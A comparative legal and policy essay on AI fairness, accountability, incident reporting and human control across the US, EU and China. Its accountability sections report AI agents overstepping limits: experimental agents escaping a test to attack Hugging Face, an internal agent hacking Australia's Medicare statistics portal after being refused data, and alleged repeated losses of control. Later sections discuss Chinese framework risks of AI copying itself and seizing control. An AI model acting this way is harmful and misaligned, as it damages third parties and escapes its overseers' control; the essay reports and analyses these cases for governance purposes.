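Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

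The statute does not specify how large the disparity must be. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. A fixed ratio is easy to apply but unreliable for small groups, as Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

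On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing anti-discrimination laws on the basis of disparate impact, National Law Review reported. He objected in the order that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The Justice Department later quoted this wording.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers, went further in June, concluding that the EEOC's reading of the law was unconstitutional because it pushed employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

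The lawyers kept the three steps but made each one harder for the applicant. Aptitude tests and background checks now count as job-related unless shown otherwise, and a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" to the business. The applicant must prove that the practice alone caused the gap. The alternative must work just as well, and if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands.

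In the hiring example, where the ratio is 0.40, the Guidelines would require the employer to produce a study showing that its software predicts performance. Under the new reading, a court would probably treat the software as job-related from the start, and the applicant would have to show that the software caused the gap, even though perfect software would have produced the same gap.

Former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws reject the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence that only one justice signed.

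The opinion does not change Title VII or stop applicants from suing, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that claims under state law survive. Judges can also disagree with the opinion. The main change so far is in what federal agencies will do. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its repeal of the Guidelines to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected that the repeal would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, which would make disparities harder to find.

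### The European Union

The European doctrine, called indirect discrimination, comes from the American one. Britain borrowed the idea from *Griggs* for its Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, and European judges and legislators developed it from the 1980s. Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, an apparently neutral criterion is unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives cover race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

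Showing that a selection method is necessary is much harder than showing that it is helpful. If a less harmful way of selecting staff would serve the aim, the employer's method isn't necessary. Once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

EU law has no four-fifths rule. The *Seymour-Smith* case concerned a British rule that only people with two years in a job could claim unfair dismissal. Among men, 77.4% met this condition, compared with 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89 that would comfortably pass the American guideline. The European Court of Justice doubted that the gap was large enough to count, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. In 2000, Britain's highest court found that the gap did count, though it accepted the government's justification for the rule.

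The AI Act adds duties for companies that develop high-risk systems, including hiring software. They must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent or reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. The Act does not specify an acceptable selection ratio or error rate. The EU has postponed these duties, along with others.

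The Act could still help an applicant who sues. People rejected by software rarely know how it treated other applicants, and a developer that has tested its data for bias will have records of what it found. But a company could follow the Act's procedure carefully and still sell software that a court considers indirectly discriminatory.

### China

China's best-known rules on algorithmic fairness concern prices. Consumers had complained that shopping and travel platforms charged loyal customers more than new ones. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair and impartial, and forbids "unreasonable" differences in prices and other terms of trade. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 specifically forbid platforms from using consumers' preferences and buying habits to impose such differences.

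In China, a victim of discriminatory pricing need not belong to a disadvantaged group. A wealthy man who pays extra for a hotel room because he always books the same chain could have a complaint there. American and EU discrimination law would give him one only if the price difference tracked something like his sex or race.

China regulates generated content separately. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public to take effective steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. This duty applies to the choice of training data as well as to the finished service. Technical requirements published in 2024 call for at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of prohibited content, which includes discriminatory content, threats to state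 security and infringements of other people's rights.

Chinese law also bans sex discrimination in hiring. A 2022 revision of the law on women's rights forbids employers from advertising jobs for men only or asking women whether they plan to have children. However, no national statute defines indirect discrimination, so a woman rejected by software that favors applicants without career breaks would have a weaker case than in the EU.

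### The five questions applied

| Rule | Who owes the duty, and to whom? | What conduct? | What threshold? | Who judges, with what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact | Employers, to applicants and staff | Avoiding practices with unequal effects that the business doesn't need | None in the statute; four-fifths in the 1978 Guidelines | Courts, which can order hiring and back pay |
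| EU indirect discrimination | Employers, to applicants and staff | Avoiding criteria that disadvantage a group, unless necessary for a legitimate aim | "Particular disadvantage" | National courts, which can award compensation |
| EU AI Act data rules | Developers of high-risk systems, mainly to regulators | Checking data for bias and reducing it | "Appropriate" measures | National authorities, which can impose fines |
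| Chinese pricing rules | Companies that automate decisions about people, to those people | Avoiding unreasonable differences in price and terms | "Unreasonable" | Regulators, which can impose fines, and courts, which can award damages |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Providers of public services, to users and the state | Preventing discriminatory content | 90% of sampled answers acceptable | The internet regulator, which can suspend the service |

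The American and EU rules on hiring resemble each other most. They bind the same people, protect the same people, and judge a hiring practice by its effects, its justification and the alternatives to it. They differ mainly in how strong the justification must be, and that difference has grown since 2025. The Chinese rules cover different conduct. A recruitment chatbot that never wrote anything demeaning about women but shortlisted half as many women as men would satisfy the Chinese content rule, but could prompt a lawsuit in Europe.

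This divergence is larger than the one Fung and Etienne saw in the wording of the Chinese and European fairness principles, and comparing the principles would not have revealed it.

### Conflict and difference

Two duties conflict if no design can satisfy both. For most of the duties here, a stricter design would satisfy both, so they differ without conflicting. An employer that can prove to a European court that every criterion in its software is necessary has more than enough evidence for an American court. If two versions of the software predict performance equally well, choosing the one with the smaller gap between groups fits both the EU's necessity test and the third step of an American claim.

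The same is true of prices. EU consumer law requires online sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price, but doesn't generally forbid the practice. A platform that charged everyone the same price would comply in both China and the EU.

Even where one design meets both duties, proof that it meets one may not show that it meets the other. A European judge who read a Chinese test report on a chatbot's answers would learn almost nothing about whom the chatbot shortlists.

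The impossibility results would create a true conflict if one country required equal precision and another required equal false positive rates for the same software. None of the three jurisdictions has such a rule for hiring, and none requires employers to adjust women's scores until shortlisting rates match, as the imaginary Country B did. Title VII has expressly banned adjusting test scores by race or sex since 1991, and the European Court of Justice has rejected rules that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men.

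European and American law come closest to a true conflict over motive. Suppose a developer finds that its software favours one ethnic group because it rewards degrees from certain universities, and removes that criterion to narrow the gap. The EU's AI Act asks for this kind of correction. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An American employer that asked for the change could therefore be accused of discriminating against the group the software had favoured.

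Engineers cannot design around this, because the same code would be lawful or unlawful depending on why someone changed it. The opinion doesn't fully resolve the problem for American employers either. They may be liable if they refuse an equally effective alternative with less disparity, but may be accused of racial balancing if they adopt it to reduce the disparity. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) notes that the EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines in mid-2026, so employers that went further and gave a group explicit preference can no longer cite them in their defense.

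Still, the developer could avoid the conflict for now by selling different versions in the two markets, or by justifying the change with evidence that the degrees didn't predict performance. American courts may also reject the theory. If they accepted it, a company that wanted to sell one product worldwide would have a serious problem.

### Whether different measures make fairness meaningless

One reply is that legal systems have always measured fairness differently in different settings, and nobody concludes that the word is meaningless. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues also note that some laws require equal rates, but that in other settings equal rates are neither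 feasible nor desirable. If a hereditary disease were far more common in one population than in another, a hospital whose test found it equally often in both would be treating people badly.

American law already works this way. The Office of Legal Counsel limited its argument to Title VII and did not address the age discrimination statute, under which the Supreme Court also allows disparate-impact claims. The office reasons that the Constitution treats classifications by age less strictly than those by race. An employer might therefore face one test when its software rejects older applicants and another when it rejects Black applicants, and both tests could be correct.

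The reply is persuasive against the claim that the impossibility results prove fairness has no meaning. Those results show that a lawmaker has to choose a measure of fairness, and the setting often gives good reasons for choosing a particular one. The reply also explains some of the difference between China and the other two, since rules about hotel prices and rules about hiring should probably use different tests.

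Between 2024 and 2026, the United States government changed its mind about what Title VII required. The setting and the statute's text stayed the same, so neither explains the change. Both sides appealed to *Griggs*, much as Gallie would expect of people arguing over a contested concept. By late 2026, the government's reading of fairness in hiring was further from Europe's than it had been in 2019, when the EU's experts wrote their guidelines.

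## Who must answer to whom under the principle of accountability

The fairness rules differ mainly in what an employer or platform must do, while on accountability, governments differ more over who does the judging. The principle that "AI developers should be accountable" specifies who must answer, but not who may question them or what happens if their answers are inadequate.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the EU, Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's boss. Bovens insists on consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal,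 such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

By this definition, a developer that publishes a safety report is transparent but not yet accountable, since nobody in particular has to read the report or respond to it. A forum can also have only some of these powers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to ask whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

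Translation adds to the uncertainty. Bovens points out that French, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and don't separate it from "responsibility". One government might therefore sign an accountability principle with developers' sense of duty in mind, while another has lawsuits in mind. The OECD's principle makes "AI actors" accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. China's 2019 principles call for an accountability mechanism that clarifies the responsibilities of developers, users and recipients. Neither specifies a forum or a penalty, so national laws have had to supply them.

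### The European Union

Under the AI Act, organisations usually answer to a regulator. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, must test and document high-risk systems and report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must monitor them and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so few companies owe these reports yet.

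Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

People harmed by AI have less to rely on. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let them ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. However, only individuals can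 claim under it, so if an AI agent hacked a government agency's server, the agency would need to use another law.

### China

Chinese developers answer mainly to the state, both for how their software works and for what it writes. Companies covered by the algorithm filing rule described earlier must file with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launching a service. The 2023 measures on generative AI extend filing to chatbots and make the provider responsible for output as if it had produced the content itself. If a chatbot writes something illegal, the provider must stop the output, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

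Courts can serve as a forum too. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan to the licensee of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, because the service generated images of the character. Regulators have stronger tools. For a medical robot, Sharma and colleagues list fines, loss of a licence and personal liability among the possible penalties in China.

### The United States

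Americans harmed by AI can sue for negligence or, sometimes, for a defective product. Courts haven't resolved when AI software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-defect claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties settled before trial. Mission Local reported that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026.

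U.S. states have begun to make AI developers answer to government. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law firm O'Melveny says the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, set a 72-hour reporting deadline and a start date of January 2027.

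SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It does not set a level of safety that models must meet. But a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so it largely writes the standard by which the Attorney General will judge it. A developer that promises less therefore has less to answer for. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

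The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Developers still have to comply with the state laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

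### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

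OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

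OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of this first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines.

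Australia already had some reporting duties, but they were designed for other problems. For example, the 2024 cyber security bill required businesses that paid hackers a ransom to report the payment within 72 hours, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. That duty falls on the victim, but in this case the company whose software carried out the attack knew about it weeks before the victim did.

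Criminal law also fits the case poorly, because hacking offences generally require intent and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review also recommended looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors could presumably use one against a company that did not mean to hack anyone but took too little care to stop its agents from doing so. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

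### The same breach under the three regimes

Suppose the agent had broken into a similar portal in the EU, China or California, and that its developer did business there. The answers below are partly guesses, because nobody wrote these rules with such a case in mind.

| Place | Would the developer have to report? | To whom, and how fast? | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Possibly | The AI Office, within five days under a voluntary code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
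| China | Probably not, though the portal's operator might | The operator's superiors or the internet regulator, within one to four hours | Fines, mainly for the operator |
| California | Probably not | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days if the incident qualified | $1 million per violation |

In the EU, the five-day deadline comes from a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, and it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model. Lawyers could argue over whether this breach was serious enough and whether the duty covers an internal model. The second question is open because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, while the Commission expects developers of the most capable models to manage risks from the start of training. The Act's definition of a serious incident also doesn't specify whether harm outside Europe counts, which would matter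 for the real breach.

China's rules on generative AI exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public. Its rules on cybersecurity incidents apply to whoever operates the affected network, and only above a certain severity. A regulator might count an agent's escape from a developer's own systems as an incident on the developer's network too, but the rules don't mention agents.

California's response is the easiest to predict. A state official told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Medicare breach, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, probably would not have met it either. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California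 Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But they need not include a hacked statistics portal in a summary of catastrophic risks.

Even if one of these duties had applied, it would have removed only part of the delay. Counting from August 12, a fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and a five-day deadline on August 17. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both deadlines run from the day the company finds out. In the July attack, KQED reports, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. A developer that monitors its agents badly will therefore have less to report, unless the law also requires it to look for breaches.

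California's law sends these reports to a state emergency office, and the EU's sends them to regulators. Neither requires a developer to warn an organisation hacked by its agent. OpenAI could therefore have met the deadlines in both laws while Services Australia kept running a vulnerable server.

So far, the most serious consequences have come from older law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. In Bovens's terms, the dispute is partly about whether the forum can make the actor explain itself.

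### Whether one company can meet all the duties

A developer could mostly comply with all the incident-reporting rules at once by adopting the broadest definition of an incident and the shortest deadline. It would still have to report to each regulator separately, because a report to California doesn't fulfill the duty to report to the EU. Auditors in each place would also expect different evidence, as Sharma and colleagues found.

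SB 53 contains a partial remedy. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California can designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows those rules also satisfies California's. A similar clause for foreign rules would make reporting duties fully compatible.

A conflict could arise when a regulator asks for more detail. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Beijing's approval. If a Chinese developer's AI agent hacked a French hospital, the EU's AI Office might demand logs stored in Shanghai. If the AI Office counted as a law enforcement body and Beijing refused approval, the developer would have to break either Chinese or EU law.

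### Why reporting may be the easiest part to align

Governments can agree that a company must report an incident without agreeing on who was at fault or who should pay. They can also reconcile different reporting deadlines by choosing the shortest, but it is harder to reconcile a legal rule that presumes fault with one that requires proof of it. The EU's standard deadline for high-risk systems and California's for frontier models are both 15 days. This helps explain how Siddiqui and colleagues could find weak overlap on liability and disclosure in general even though narrower reporting rules look fairly similar.

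Companies also resist reporting less than they resist other duties. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, though they have no common rules on liability.

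Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder. A Chinese regulator wants to know when a chatbot produces banned political content, which an American regulator could hardly punish under the First Amendment. Under California's threshold, an attack by hundreds of agents went unreported. Governments could probably start with a short list, such as break-ins by AI agents and escapes from a developer's control, and leave content to national law. But reporting is only the first stage of accountability as Bovens defines it. Reporting rules are easy to align partly because they postpone the argument about judgement and consequences.

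### Secrecy and national security

Companies worry that incident reports will expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits, and they may search less thoroughly for incidents if every discovery can be used against them. California exempts the reports from public records requests and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The summary must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Australia's 2024 bill similarly limited how officials could share what companies told them about cyber incidents. Such protections probably encourage honest reports, but they leave the public relying on regulators to ask the right questions.

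National security is a more serious obstacle between rivals. A useful report on a break-in describes how the agent got in, and a hostile government could use that description to repeat the break-in until someone fixes the flaw. The report may also reveal what an unreleased model can do. One option would be to send the technical details only to the victim and give other governments a short notice of what kind of system was involved, what it did and whether the developer had regained control. Washington could then learn that a Chinese agent had escaped, but not which flaw it had used.

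That would work for accidents at private companies, if governments trusted the notices, but it would do little about agents that governments run themselves. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an intelligence agency whose agent had accidentally accessed a foreign health database would have strong reasons not to report it.

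## What controllability and human control mean to different governments

Most accountability rules apply after an AI system has caused trouble. Governments also want people to control AI before that happens, and hardly anyone objects. But officials use "control" to mean at least four different things, so an agreement to keep AI under control could refer to any of them.

### Four meanings of control

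| Kind of control | Who controls what | What losing it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A state, over the chips, software and skills its AI industry needs | A foreign government blocks chip exports, and new data centres stand empty |
| Content and social effects | A government, over what AI systems tell the public and how they change society | A chatbot spreads a rumour that starts a bank run |
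| Oversight | The people running a system, over what it does | An agent keeps working after its operator tells it to stop |
| Force | Commanders, over what their weapons attack | A drone fires on a target that no person would have approved |

A country can have some of these kinds of control without the others. Suppose a Chinese company builds an AI agent on Chinese-made chips and trains it never to write anything the censors would object to. If the agent kept running after being told to stop, the state would still control the supply of chips and what the agent writes, but the operator would have lost control of the agent. An American lab that could shut down any of its agents in seconds might still depend on a chip factory in Taiwan.

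Every country cares about more than one kind of control. The United States also tries to control supply, largely by deciding who may buy advanced chips. In Chinese, however, officials often use the same word for several of these meanings.

### How *kekong* entered AI policy

Translators usually render the Chinese word *kekong* (可控) as "controllable". The first character means "can" and the second "control", but the word doesn't indicate who does the controlling.

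Controllability became a trade issue in the mid-2010s as part of the Chinese phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable". In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to make at least 75% of their information technology secure and controllable by 2019. Foreign suppliers feared that they would have to hand over source code or lose the business, and the regulator suspended the rules after the suppliers protested.

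Chinese experts soon used the phrase for AI. In a white paper that DigiChina translated in 2019, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology called for "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms. Its concern in that passage was supply. It described Chinese AI as an inverted triangle, heavy on applications and light on foundations, and wanted to end the "stranglehold" on those foundations. It also applied the idea of control to social effects, recommending that the impact of new technology on industry and society be kept "within the controllable range".

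China's 2019 principles use the word differently again. The fifth principle is titled *anquan kekong*, the same four characters as in the banking rules, but its text is about making AI systems more transparent, explainable and reliable and improving their *kekongxing* (可控性), or "controllability". It does not mention chips or foreign suppliers. An engineer could read it as a call for better oversight. The principle ends with the goal of being able to assess AI safety and exercise *guankong* (管控), the kind of control a regulator has over an industry.

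Translation can hide this history. A translator may render *anquan* as "secure" in a trade dispute and "safe" in an ethics text, so an English reader would have little reason to connect the two, though a Chinese official would recognise a familiar slogan. Still, the text of the principle describes how AI systems should work, so it should not be read as a hidden statement about chips.

### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

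The three civilian meanings appear together in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). TC260 is a committee under the Cyberspace Administration that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework's list of risks includes "certain countries" using export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain, and AI-generated content that threatens "ideological security". The list ends with the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable", where a system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

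The proposed remedies hardly address that last risk. TC260 classed it as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. For the whole group, it recommended checking training data and outputs for discrimination and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Neither would do much about a system that had already copied itself to servers abroad.

TC260 took the risk of losing control of AI more seriously in Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with loss of control. It calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

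In Chinese, the framework's new principle is *kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong* (可信应用、防范失控), "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Chinese speakers use *shikong* for cars, crowds and public opinion that get out of control, so the word alone doesn't prove that TC260 had runaway AI in mind. The framework's description of the risk is much clearer. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage about sudden leaps in intelligence that could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control".

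The concerns in the passage are close to those of many Western researchers. But Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whom Jiang quotes, summarised the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An American safety researcher would probably have listed only humanity's survival, or perhaps national security as well.

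### The 2026 guidelines

In May 2026 TC260 published guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that the guidelines call for "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" at key stages, so that AI doesn't replace too much human decision-making. They also advise people not to become dependent on AI for emotional support, and urge information services to guard against "cognitive degradation". The same document thus still covers both oversight and social effects, though much of its advice on social effects would be familiar to Western parents.

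The guidelines also encourage companies to give open access to their models, which makes some kinds of oversight harder. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Open models can make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, so a policy that gives it more control over supply may also make a system harder to stop. Framework 2.0 discusses the risks of open models, but Sheehan and Singer call its remedies "unsatisfying" because it recommends little more than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

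Neither the frameworks nor the guidelines are binding. A company that built no circuit breaker would not break any law by ignoring them.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act legally requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

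An employer that used software to reject job applicants would therefore need someone who could overrule it. That person might still approve whatever the software suggested, especially with many applications to review and little time. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, it also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border authorities.

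What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is close to what China's standards committee TC260 recommends, and one well-designed stop button could satisfy both. Their purposes differ more. Article 14 aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including their rights against a government agency that uses AI. The Chinese texts also mention citizens' rights, but leave more room for a regulator to put stability first.

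### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems. The best-known American rule for them is a 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, that requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. Senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. American diplomats have told other governments that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

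In a 2022 paper for UN talks on these weapons, China distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

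An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must comply with the laws of war.

Suppose an army sends out a drone to find and destroy enemy radars. The drone chooses its own targets, and its operator can recall it by radio. The American directive would permit this drone if it passed the required reviews and the commander used appropriate judgment in launching it. The drone could also be acceptable under the Chinese paper. If the enemy jams the radio, the operator can no longer suspend the attack, so the drone stops meeting the Chinese conditions for an acceptable weapon. But it also lacks some of the features of an unacceptable weapon, because it still attacks only radars and learns nothing new.

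If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as the list suggests, a ban would restrict armies very little, because few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might kill their own soldiers. The American directive applies to many more real weapons, but it requires a review rather than banning them.

### The five questions applied

| Text | Who owes the duty, and to whom? | What conduct? | What threshold? | Who judges, with what consequence? |
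|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 and the 2026 guidelines | Developers, providers and users, to society in general | Keeping final decisions with people and being able to intervene | "Critical" or "key" stages; "extreme situations" for circuit breakers | Nobody, unless regulators turn the advice into binding rules |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, mainly to regulators | Building in oversight and assigning competent staff | "Effective" oversight, in proportion to the risk | National authorities, which can impose fines |
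| US weapons directive | Military officials and commanders, to the department's leaders | Designing, testing and using weapons so that people can exercise judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Senior defense officials, who can refuse approval |
| China's UN paper | States, to each other, if they agreed to it | Giving up unacceptable weapons | Apparently all five features | Nobody yet |

The EU and China ask for similar conduct in civilian systems, but only the EU has made it an obligation, and companies do not have to meet it yet. The two military texts address largely different questions. The Pentagon's directive sets out how American officials approve a weapon, while China's paper proposes a limit for all states without explaining how China's own army would apply it.

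### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have also made statements to each other about human control. The clearest came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments wrote afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

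The Chinese wording, which CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) repeats, is more exact than the 2019 principles because *you renlei kongzhi* (由人类控制), "controlled by humans", specifies who has control, while *kekong* does not. The sentence can mean either that humans should control the decision to use the weapons or that the two countries should uphold their decision to let humans control that use. Either reading would rule out a computer that launched missiles by itself.

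The understanding is short and narrow, and the two sides' accounts of it match. It doesn't cover much of what could go wrong. For example, if an AI system falsely detected an incoming attack and a president believed the warning and fired back, a human would still have made the decision, as the understanding requires. Neither side offered a way to check the other's systems, but a promise not to automate a launch may be easier to keep than most, since no leader wants to lose the power to decide.

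### The Washington summit and the name of the technology

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that, on the morning of the main talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, and that this language let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

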